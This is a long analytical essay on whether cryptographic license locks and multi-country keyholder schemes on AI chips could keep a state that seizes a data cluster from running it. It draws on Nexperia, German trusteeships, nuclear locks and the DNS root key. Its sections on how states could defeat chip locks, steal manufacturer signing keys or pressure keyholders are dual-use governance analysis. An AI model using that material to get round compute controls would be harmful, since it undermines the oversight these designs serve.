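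China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (2026) reports that Honda had to halt production of some vehicles and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers. Meanwhile, the Chinese unit stopped obeying headquarters. In *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accuses local managers of misappropriating the company's official seals, opening unauthorized bank accounts and refusing to pay for wafers.

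On October 26 headquarters stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan but kept selling them directly to customers. The Chinese unit's chief executive later said its systems had gone offline and it could no longer reach data held abroad, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days. By then the United States and China had agreed that chip exports from China would resume, and the United States had suspended its ownership rule for a year. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) called China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill". But he did not revoke the order, and the court's measures remained in force.

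The two halves have fought in court ever since. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and found that the split had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto. In May Wingtech sued in Dongguan under a Chinese law that lets companies claim damages from anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions against them. It asked for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and, if the defendants could not get the Dutch measures lifted, Nexperia's businesses for free.

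In August the Dongguan court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, including shares in Chinese subsidiaries, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations. Nexperia has in turn demanded $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they built a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

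On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia, or face fines of up to €300 million. It also confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for a long-term solution, and they are now sounding out investors. Wingtech says these officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese businesses while outside investors took control of the rest, which it called expropriation. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

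Dutch headquarters kept the European wafer factories but lost access to the Chinese packaging plants. The Chinese unit had packaging plants but no wafers, much as a state that seized a governed cluster would have chips but no signatures. According to its own executives, the unit found Chinese wafer suppliers, built its own operations system by May 2026, and reached mass production less than 11 months after the cutoff. In September they expected all three main product lines to have a fully domestic supply chain by the end of the year.

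The unit could do this because other companies know how to make simple wafers. But only the keyholders can produce a valid signature, so a state has no other supplier unless it can defeat the locks.

### Germany's trusteeships

Germany took control of two Russian energy companies in 2022. One, Gazprom Germania, was a subsidiary of Russia's state gas company and owned western Europe's largest gas storage site, at Rehden, which was almost empty that spring. In April, after Gazprom tried to give up the subsidiary, the German economics ministry put it under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency, the country's energy regulator.

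The agency could run the storage sites and the trading business, and Germany began refilling Rehden, but the agency could not make Russia deliver gas. In May Russia banned deliveries to Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries. They had to buy replacement gas at much higher prices, with the help of large state loans. Germany nationalized the company that November by canceling Gazprom's shares and issuing new ones to the state. Russia's refusal resembled keyholders declining to renew a license, except that Germany could buy gas elsewhere.

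In September 2022 Germany also put two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under the agency's control. They own stakes in three refineries, including 54.17% of one in Schwedt, near Berlin. Under the trusteeship, Rosneft remained the legal owner but could not manage the assets. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) notes that Germany had to renew the arrangement every six months. Germany's highest administrative court upheld the trusteeship in March 2023.

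This trusteeship helped the business keep its suppliers. Contractors and partners had been leaving because of the subsidiaries' links to Russia, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*, and the ministry worried that someone would refuse to provide an essential service. A takeover can therefore reassure suppliers who distrust the old owner more than the state. Keyholders who thought an operator was dangerous might similarly be willing to sign for a government that replaced it.

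Because Rosneft remained the owner, the refineries were exposed when the United States sanctioned Rosneft in October 2025. Germany was in full charge of the refineries but needed an American exemption to keep them running normally, and the exemption at first ran only until April 29, 2026. NV's *U.S. to exempt Rosneft’s German subsidiary from sanctions indefinitely* reports that Germany had trouble finding a buyer and avoided nationalization for fear of Russia's response. In February 2026 Germany made the trusteeship indefinite, although it remains tied to the European Union's sanctions on Russia, according to OSW (2026).

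### Danone and Carlsberg in Russia

In July 2023 President Vladimir Putin placed the Russian businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg under the "temporary management" of the state property agency. Both companies had been trying to sell those businesses and leave Russia. The new head of Danone's Russian business was a nephew of Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya.

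Russia could operate nearly everything it had taken. The dairies and breweries had local ingredients and local workers who already knew the recipes. The foreign owners could withhold little besides their brands. In October 2023 Carlsberg ended the licenses that let Baltika, its Russian subsidiary, make Carlsberg's international beers, and Danone's former business changed its name. Police arrested two Baltika executives that November in a dispute over the company's intellectual property. Both owners sold their Russian businesses in 2024, Danone for less than $200 million.

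The comparison with a governed cluster is weak because brand licenses depend on courts to enforce them. Baltika can keep brewing the same beer if a Russian judge lets it ignore a license. A governed chip checks its license itself, so a favorable ruling would not help the state. But a state does not always need the owner's cooperation, and a seized data center would be much easier to run if the operator had trained local staff and kept plenty of spare parts.

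### What makes expropriation costly

Many countries have signed investment treaties that let foreign investors take a government to an international tribunal. The treaty between China and the Netherlands gives Wingtech this right, but Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* casts doubt on whether the minister's order amounted to expropriation. A tribunal would ask whether the order substantially deprived Wingtech of its rights, for example by taking over daily management. The minister could block or reverse decisions but had not yet done so.

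Wingtech might also argue that the Netherlands treated it unfairly by applying a law meant for wartime or similar emergencies, but it would probably have to prove something close to bad faith. The treaty has no exception for national security, so the Netherlands might need to show that it faced a grave and imminent danger and had no milder option. Compensation is harder to win when a government's order takes less control from the owner, so a government might choose a light form of control to keep its costs low.

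The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* reports that Wingtech sought arbitration in January 2026 for up to $8 billion. That August, the company was still discussing treaty claims it could bring, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Techzine reports that legal experts think Wingtech is unlikely to receive full compensation.

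Even successful claims take years. Shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia broke up in the 2000s, began their case in 2005 and won $50 billion in 2014. Russia fought the award in Dutch courts until it lost its final appeal in October 2025, and it has refused to pay. A state that seized a cluster could train and replace several generations of models in that time.

Many investors also have no treaty to rely on. The United States has no investment treaty of this kind with China, Japan or most of western Europe, and such treaties generally do not protect a company from its own government.

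Retaliation can work much faster. China's export ban contributed to the suspension of the Dutch order within 50 days, before the treaty's six-month waiting period ended. The ban worked because European carmakers needed chips from Dongguan. Foreign keyholders could put similar pressure on a state that needed their signatures, and chipmakers could refuse to send it spare parts or new processors. American operators in the Gulf have some such protection because their hosts want more American chips. The US government would have less to fear from American chip designers, although it would still need TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

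A takeover can also last longer if the company depends on foreign governments. The officials running Nexperia say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company because of export controls and other policies in countries where it does business.

Governments also worry about scaring away future investors, but this matters less to a state that has already lost them. By the time Russia took over Danone's and Carlsberg's businesses, many Western companies had left or were trying to. A government that expected AI to transform its economy might likewise care little about ordinary investment.

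### Bostrom's case for wide ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that wide ownership could discourage governments from confiscating AI companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that companies developing artificial general intelligence sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rivals such as China, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country.

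Bostrom argues that property law is old and well tested, whereas an institution invented for AI would have no record. If politicians, wealthy families and pension funds owned shares, they would have personal reasons to defend the company. They might also fear that one confiscation would put their other property at risk. Foreign governments with a share of the profits and some votes would have less reason to sabotage the company or race against it. Bostrom would add public pledges, treaties and overseas holding companies, and spread data centers across several countries so that no single government could seize them all.

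One of these additional measures is a form of multi-keyholder control. Several countries would each hold a key and regularly send signed messages to American data centers, which would run only as long as enough messages arrived. In Bostrom's example, any two-thirds of the countries could stop the data centers, but no single country could.

With nine countries, four signatures would be enough to keep the chips running, so the chips would stop only if six countries refused to sign. This 4-of-9 rule would give weak protection against misuse, since an American government with four cooperative allies could ignore the other five. But Bostrom's keys have the narrower purpose of letting foreign investors resist a confiscation, and the countries would not have to approve each training run.

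Bostrom acknowledges that AI companies may be more tempting targets than arms manufacturers because they might make enormous profits, become central to national security, and employ few people while the public blames them for lost jobs. He compares his model with alternatives he considers realistic, such as a project run by the US government, in which the government would already have the control he hopes to deny it.

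The model looks much less secure if a government believes that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else. Angering investors would then seem a minor concern, and the government could reduce their anger by paying them. Shareholders would have little reason to keep fighting if they received full price for their shares, or if they kept their shares and dividends while an official ran the company. Neither arrangement would preserve the keyholders' veto, so safeguards for investors' money can't be relied on to protect shared control.

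Wide ownership should help more when many people have to agree to a seizure. Under *Youngstown*, a president generally needs authority from Congress to seize a company, and legislators whose voters and donors own shares may hesitate to grant it. Wide ownership would help less if an existing statute allowed the seizure, or if one leader controlled the legislature.

Nexperia is only a partial test, because it had one Chinese owner on an American blacklist rather than millions of shareholders around the world. Still, neither Wingtech's ownership nor its treaty rights deterred the Dutch government, while the plant in Dongguan gave China leverage. This supports Bostrom's suggestion of putting data centers in several countries more than it supports wide shareholding. He notes that foreign governments could seize the data centers on their territory if the United States broke its promises. Those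 governments could also seize the data centers without any such breach.

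## How well the locks hold once a state has the chips

A state that has seized a governed cluster but can't get signatures holds thousands of chips that will stop when their licenses run out. It can tell its laboratories to find a way to keep them running. Nobody knows how long that would take, because nobody has yet produced AI chips with this kind of lock for a laboratory to test. The best available evidence comes from the designers' own estimates, similar devices, and the locks on nuclear weapons.

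### Why physical possession is the hardest case

Unlike most security hardware, which protects a device's owner from outsiders, a license lock has to work against the owner, who can open the device, measure it, and control everything that goes in and out. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the iPhone's block on unauthorized apps as a successful hardware lock. But it warns that companies don't typically design such locks to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and that versions for AI chips would need to be "significantly hardened". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the same concern about confidential computing, which isolates data inside a processor.

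A state with 100,000 chips could also destroy hundreds of them while its engineers learn how the lock works, whereas someone who has stolen one chip can't risk ruining it. If the engineers find a flaw, the designers can't repair it, because the state will refuse their updates. Some of the equipment for attacking chips is getting cheaper, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, and the methods chipmakers use to find manufacturing faults can help an attacker inspect and alter a chip.

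After an open seizure, the state no longer has to hide its work from inspectors and potential whistleblowers, so it can involve more people than those it trusts to keep a secret. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a government that has openly broken an agreement might assign thousands of experts to look for flaws.

Ansari thinks that no lock is tamper-proof, so designers should aim for locks that show evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That standard is sensible for a treaty whose members want to appear honest, but it would do little to help keyholders after a state has expelled the inspectors.

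### Licensing through firmware

The quickest lock to deploy is offline licensing through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. The chip needs no internet connection because its owner can request a license by other means and load it as a file. Petrie designed a version in 2024 to make smuggled and stolen chips useless. A proof of concept might take three months to build, and a more robust version six months. Chips already in use could receive it as an update within about a year.

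Petrie acknowledges that this design is vulnerable to physical attack. Its main protection is that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That could stop a smuggler, but a state can buy the equipment. A flaw in the firmware would be worse, because the same exploit could work on every unpatched chip.

Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra features on some of its processors, so the basic idea works commercially. For AI chips, companies and governments are concentrating on location checks instead. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry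 Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the semiconductor industry's trade association called these checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but that a congressman says Nvidia told him privately it could implement them. Location checks can help catch smugglers, but they would not stop a state from using a cluster that everyone knows it has seized.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

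Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a small guarantee processor to an AI chip to monitor its work and enforce the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure to protect the chip and the processor from tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so the chip could not do useful work without it.

Petrie and Aarne describe two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one has sensors and its own power supply, and permanently disables the chip if it detects a breach. They think only the tamper-responsive kind is suitable against a state that breaks the rules openly.

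Companies have used secure enclosures for decades to protect devices that store cryptographic keys. As of April 2025, four devices on the market had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne nonetheless think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They could not estimate the cost of defeating each additional device.

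An enclosure for AI chips is also harder to build, because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the cooling system has to carry that heat through the protective wall. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to develop, but one breach would expose every chip inside. Technicians would also have to leave broken chips in place or open the enclosure to replace them.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers companies planned to build before 2030. They estimated that chip designers would need one to four years to build the hardware into their products. Older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. In April 2026 Ansari still rated the technology as needing research and development, so 2027 now looks unrealistic.

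### Off-switches spread through the chip

The off-switches that Petrie proposed in September 2025 would be much harder to remove, because each of the thousands of small circuits that check a license would also do part of the chip's essential work. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits on every chip without damaging the parts around them, whereas an attack on an ordinary computer usually requires finding only one weakness.

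Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The main version stores only public keys, so the chip holds no secret to extract. Petrie would also mix several types of circuit, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical or engineering mistake would not defeat them all.

The license allowance in each circuit would start at zero whenever the chip was switched on, so a state that seized a cluster would get its unused allowance only if the power stayed on. An operator with enough warning could shut down the cluster before the police arrived, leaving them with chips that needed new licenses immediately.

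Petrie designed this system mainly to stop a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession only as a more ambitious test. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once engineers had added defenses against physical attack. The circuits would be spread across the chip without a shared protective wall. A flexHEG enclosure concentrates its defenses in one place, but this creates a single point of failure. The two designs could work together, and Petrie suggests adding an enclosure as an extra layer. The off-switches would take years to design and manufacture, and leading chip designers would have to cooperate.

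### The cost of unlocking a whole cluster

A state's cost for defeating the locks has two parts. It must pay a fixed cost, F, to discover a method that works, and then a cost per chip, c, to apply it. For N chips, the total is

F + c × N.

All figures in this example are invented. A state spends $500 million to find a method, then uses it on a cluster of 100,000 chips that would cost $30,000 each to buy.

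| What the method requires | Cost per chip | Total for 100 chips | Total for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult work on every chip | $20,000 | $502 million | $2.5 billion |
| Simple work on every chip | $500 | About $500 million | $550 million |
| One secret that opens every chip | Almost nothing | About $500 million | About $500 million |

The fixed cost is only a sixth of the cluster's $3 billion price, so it probably would not deter a state that badly wanted the computing power. The cost per chip matters much more. If the difficult work took ten hours a chip, 100 workstations running day and night would need nearly 14 months to finish. If half the chips broke in the process, the state would end up with half a cluster. At a high enough cost per chip, the state would do better to buy unlocked chips, provided it could find a seller.

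Ansari thinks that even a very capable state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one. That is plausible if the work needs a specialist and a rare machine, but Petrie and Aarne don't estimate the cost per device, so it is hard to be confident. A state might also find a way to automate the work.

The number of chips a state must defeat depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data might require defeating only one device, while escaping a licensing system could require defeating thousands or millions. The locks may therefore be better at preventing new training than at protecting a model already on the cluster.

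A secret shared across chips is dangerous because a state has to obtain it only once. Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure that protects a chip by destroying the key to its encrypted firmware. If every chip used the same firmware, one decrypted copy could restore all of them, and a disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

The key that signs licenses is another shared secret, which is one reason to divide it among keyholders. Petrie also suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all. Chip designs could vary too, which would force a state to pay the fixed cost more than once. New generations of chips arrive about every two years and can correct earlier flaws, but not in chips a state has already seized.

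### The manufacturer as a single point of failure

A state may not need to defeat any locks if it can get the manufacturer to remove them. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any newer firmware signed with the manufacturer's key. Anyone with that signing key could therefore sign a version that ignored licenses. A state might steal the key, recruit an employee, or try to compel the company with a legal order. Unlocking each chip would then take little more than installing an update.

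FlexHEGs would reduce this risk by accepting an update only if enough of the designated parties had approved it. The embedded off-switches go further because their public keys are part of the circuit, so even the manufacturer could not change them in a finished chip.

But the manufacturer could still change the next batch of chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers, warns that someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. Ansari considers state tampering during manufacturing a more serious threat than state attacks on individual chips, because one hidden change could affect a whole production run.

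A state would have to make such a change before the chips left the factory, possibly years before it seized them. A government with the chip designer or the factory on its territory would have the best opportunity. Other governments could try to place an agent inside the company, but they could not do much about a cluster already running.

Keyholders could ask independent engineers to check the design, take apart a random sample of finished chips, and compare the two. These checks are becoming harder as chips grow more complex. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting each device with guarantee processors from three manufacturers and having it follow the majority's decision. A single dishonest manufacturer could not then remove the lock, although each additional supplier might find a way to sabotage the chips.

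### Stopping a chip or destroying it

A chip that stops running when its license expires is undamaged. If the dispute ends, the keyholders can sign a new license, and the owner loses only time. But until then, the state's engineers can keep trying to unlock the chip.

A chip that destroys itself when someone tampers with it, for example by blowing tiny fuses throughout its circuits, prevents further attempts. This raises the state's cost per chip, because each failed attempt ruins hardware the state wanted to use.

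In normal use, the danger is that an enclosure destroys its chip by mistake. If each of 100,000 enclosures did this once in 1,000 years on average, the cluster would lose about two chips a week. Operators could probably tolerate that, since hardware in large clusters already fails often. A fault common to all the enclosures would be far worse, because it could destroy much of the cluster at once.

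The damage could also be deliberate. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing flexHEGs could add a hidden way to sabotage other countries' chips. The chips might fail on command, or make small errors that slow AI development without revealing the cause. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

A state that had seized a data center could block a destruct command sent from abroad, just as it could block a remote order to switch off. The command would be more likely to work against an owner who was not expecting it, so it would suit a surprise attack better than it would protect seized chips. It would also be particularly risky, because a government that knew about it might disconnect its data centers early in a dispute, or treat an accidental shutdown as an attack and retaliate. Designers could lower these risks by having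 chips simply stop working when a license expires, and destroy themselves only when someone physically tampers with them.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could disable advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan (carried by the South China Morning Post as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). According to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, the machines cost more than €200 million each and need regular servicing and updates, through which ASML could force a remote shutdown. The sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this, but the company declined to comment to TNW (2024).

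An invader could disconnect the machines before ASML sent the shutdown order, but the machines might still stop working eventually without ASML's updates and servicing. Ordinary AI chips can keep working for years without updates from their maker, so a governed chip needs an expiring license to create a similar dependence.

The 2024 report may also have made an invasion slightly less attractive, because China could expect to gain less from capturing the factories. Locks on AI chips could deter a seizure in the same way, but only if the government considering it knew about the locks and believed they would work.

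### What nuclear locks were built to do

Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, are the closest historical example of a lock designed to survive capture. The United States developed them partly because it kept nuclear weapons at its allies' bases. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found armed aircraft ready for takeoff with foreign pilots in the cockpits, and the only American control they could see was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle.

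The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks. Engineers soon realized that a capable thief would try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code, so they designed later weapons to become unusable after an attempted bypass or too many wrong codes. The weapon then had to go back to the factory for reassembly. The newer locks took a long time to install, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

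Some experts were very confident that the later designs would prevent even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory from detonating a nuclear weapon without the code. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Defense Department manual, says more modestly that the locks "delay" deliberate unauthorized use. It lists two separate protections, one that disables critical parts on command and another that can do so after detecting tampering.

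A lock that only delays a thief could be enough, because American forces would be trying to recover the stolen weapon. Rofer, a former Los Alamos scientist, made this argument after the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey raised fears about American nuclear bombs at the Incirlik air base. Rofer thought someone might defeat the lock "within weeks or months", but would probably not have time for such careful work while well-equipped forces were searching for the bombs.

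Locks on AI chips have one advantage over locks on bombs, because a state usually needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model, while a thief needs only one working bomb. But the United States could keep the details of its nuclear locks secret, whereas keyholders from several countries would want to inspect a chip's lock before trusting it. A state could therefore begin studying the design long before it seized a cluster.

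The largest difference is that a thief with a stolen bomb would have to work while hiding from a search, whereas a state that seizes a cluster on its own territory can use its best laboratories and protect them with its own army. Unless other countries act during the delay the locks cause, the state's engineers can keep working until they break the locks or the chips become obsolete.

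## Keyholders placed abroad and the host state's sovereignty

The host state, where the cluster is located, has much less power over a keyholder who lives in another country. Its police can't arrest that person, its courts usually can't punish a refusal to sign, and its legislature can't easily transfer control of a device in a foreign office. Designers who don't trust the host can therefore place enough keys abroad that it can't reach as many as it needs to run the chips.

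But every foreign keyholder lives under a government too. Under a 5-of-9 rule, five refusals are enough to block a request, so it matters how the designers spread the foreign keys.

| Where the nine keyholders live | Can the host approve work alone? | Can one foreign state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Six in the host state, three in three other countries | Yes | No |
| Four in the host state, five in one other country | No | Yes |
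| Four in the host state, five in five other countries | No | No |
| Three in the host state, three in each of two other countries | No | No, but the two foreign states can together |

Foreign keys limit the host state's ability to run the chips, but it can always stop the work by cutting the power, even if the keyholders object.

Keyholders also have to keep their signing devices abroad and be careful about travel, because the host state's police can detain a keyholder who flies in for a conference.

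### How governments put pressure on people abroad

A host state's most direct tool against keyholders abroad is sanctions. In 2025 the United States sanctioned several judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, partly over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had canceled his booking at a hotel in France. The court had not withdrawn the warrants by the end of the year, but its judges have fixed terms and salaries that don't depend on American customers. A keyholder such as an auditing firm in Frankfurt with clients in New York would have more to lose.

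A keyholder's own government can try to shield it from foreign pressure. The European Union forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, but many left Iran anyway after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one.

An office abroad may also have a parent company in the host state. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American communications and cloud companies must hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. The Act concerns data, so it would support a demand for a key better than a demand for a signature. A device that never reveals its key would help against a demand for the key, but not if the parent replaced the subsidiary's directors with people willing to sign.

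A state can also put pressure on a keyholder abroad through their relatives at home. In early 2018 Chinese authorities detained more than 20 relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in Washington who worked for Radio Free Asia. She kept reporting, but designers can't count on every keyholder to resist such pressure.

The host can also pressure the keyholder's government. American officials began urging the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from shipping an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and the Dutch government let the export license expire the next year. China used harsher methods against Canada, detaining two Canadians in December 2018, days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the United States' request. It released them in September 2021, when she was allowed to go home.

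A host state will most readily accept keyholders from its close allies, but those allies often depend on it for defense, trade or intelligence, which makes their keyholders easier to pressure. A rival's keyholders would be harder to pressure, but the host would be much less likely to accept them. If a scheme for American data centers placed its foreign keys in Britain, Canada and Japan, its designers should assume that Washington has some power over those keys.

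### MacAskill's plan for an international project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes relying on such allies in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress published in January. He models the project on Intelsat, an organization that several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop artificial general intelligence.

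MacAskill gives the United States a large share of the project because he thinks it would otherwise refuse to join. Half of the project's computing power would be on US territory, and the US would hold 52% of the equity. The other founders would together hold 15%, and countries that follow the project's rules would share 10%. Investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

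Three arrangements would protect the other founding countries if the United States tried to take over the project after it had built AGI. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them so that two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, had to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

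A host planning to break the agreement could disconnect the kill switches first. The switches might also give small members too much power. If any founder could use them alone, New Zealand could halt a run that the other eight supported.

Splitting the weights is closer to k-of-n authorization. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a secret into shares so that a set number of them can restore it, while any fewer reveal nothing. The United States would need five other founders to unlock a stored model. But a model normally has to be decrypted while it runs, and a government that controls the building might copy it then. The chips would therefore also have to hide the weights from the people operating them.

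The voting rules may protect the other founders less than they seem to. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought all the equity on offer, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. It would then have enough votes on its own, and only the need for the founders' agreement would restrain it. The draft treaty text at the end of the plan includes the two-thirds vote but omits the founders' agreement. Since amending the treaty is also a major decision, anyone who adopts the plan should restore that condition.

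### Finnveden's alternative

In a footnote, MacAskill admits that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. He offers an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own chips at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement.

The United States would find this easier to accept because no foreign government could stop American-owned chips. A founder would also hesitate to use its power frivolously, since it would be destroying its own property. But this offers less protection, because if the United States owned half of the chips and the other founders destroyed theirs, it could continue a training run at roughly half the speed, provided the remaining chips could handle the job.

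The United States could block a destruct command sent to chips in Texas, so the other founders would do better to keep their chips at home or rely on expiring licenses.

Article V of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* takes nearly the opposite approach. It would have countries gather their AI chips in declared facilities, where other parties could monitor them more easily and destroy them if a country persisted in violating the treaty. In Finnveden's version, a founder can only deny a country that breaks the rules access to the founder's own chips, and has no power over the chips that country owns.

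### Two keys for the Thor missiles

For several years, Britain and the United States each had a physical veto over the same nuclear missiles. Under an agreement signed in February 1958, the United States supplied 60 Thor missiles, which British crews operated at bases in England. American officers kept custody of the warheads, as American law required. According to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), a launch required two keys, a British officer's to start the launch sequence and an American officer's to arm the warhead.

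The British wanted more than a promise. American bombers already used British bases on the understanding that use of the bases in an emergency would be a "joint decision" in light of the circumstances at the time. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, calls that wording an escape clause and notes that the US government refused to reaffirm a firmer commitment President Truman had made in person. During the missile talks, a British government under attack from the opposition asked for wording that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". US proposals to staff the missile sites with American servicemen were also unpopular in Britain, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

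The two vetoes were unequal. The British had the missiles, the crews and the bases, and only one American serviceman took part in a launch. Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal. They are less sure that the British could not have overridden an American one, because the Thors never received the coded locks that the United States put on other nuclear weapons. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyhole. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then fixed the fault on every missile, but another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two-key system was "a game we all played".

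Military planners also deliberately weakened the American safeguard. They first planned to store the warheads separately, but preparing the missiles would then have taken 57 hours with the warheads at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours with them at the main missile bases. With the warheads attached, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a major Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two governments decided to attach the warheads. A memorandum to the US secretary of state questioned how the United States could claim exclusive custody of a warhead when its only real control was one of two keys.

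A foreign keyholder for AI would be in the position the Americans were in with Thor, holding a key to a machine in another country's possession. The Thor case suggests that such a key is only about as effective as the lock it opens, and that a host preparing for war will want to remove anything that slows it down. Nobody tested this fully, because neither government tried to launch without the other. The comparison is also imperfect because a missile launch happens once, whereas AI keyholders can refuse to renew a license.

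Britain's say over the American bombers also depended on their staying in Britain. *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (Murphy and Dean, 1958) set out how the two leaders would speak personally before committing nuclear forces based in Britain, but it preserved the American right to withdraw the bombers and redeploy them elsewhere. A country hosting someone else's chips would similarly lose its influence if the owner could ship them home.

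Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept Britain able to leave the missile agreement by having the Americans remove a provision that would have kept it in force indefinitely. In July 1962 his government decided to retire the Thor missiles, which it considered expensive and of little use after a Soviet first strike, and the last left service in August 1963.

### The internet's root key

A system with keyholders from many countries already protects the internet's Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures that trace back to a single root key let computers check that a translation is genuine. ICANN, a California nonprofit, is responsible for that key and keeps it at two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

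About four times a year, volunteers from around the world travel to one of the sites for a filmed ceremony, where the root key signs the keys for the next three months. There are 14 volunteers, seven for each site, and at least three must attend, according to LACNIC's *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key*. The system is still in use, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records a ceremony in Culpeper on April 30.

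This resembles a 3-of-7 rule, but the volunteers take home nothing that can make a signature. Each holds a physical key to a box inside the facility, as a volunteer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The boxes hold the credentials that activate the signing device. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires everything needed to activate the device to stay on site, and publishes the PIN for the smartcards (11223344). A separate group of seven people holds shares of a recovery key. Any five shares could help restore the system after a disaster, but routine signing doesn't need them.

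Anyone who controls the building could therefore drill open the volunteers' boxes without their help. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) reports that staff have already done this to the boxes of two volunteers who resigned. When the lock on a safe failed in February 2020, a locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to get through it, and the ceremony took place four days late.

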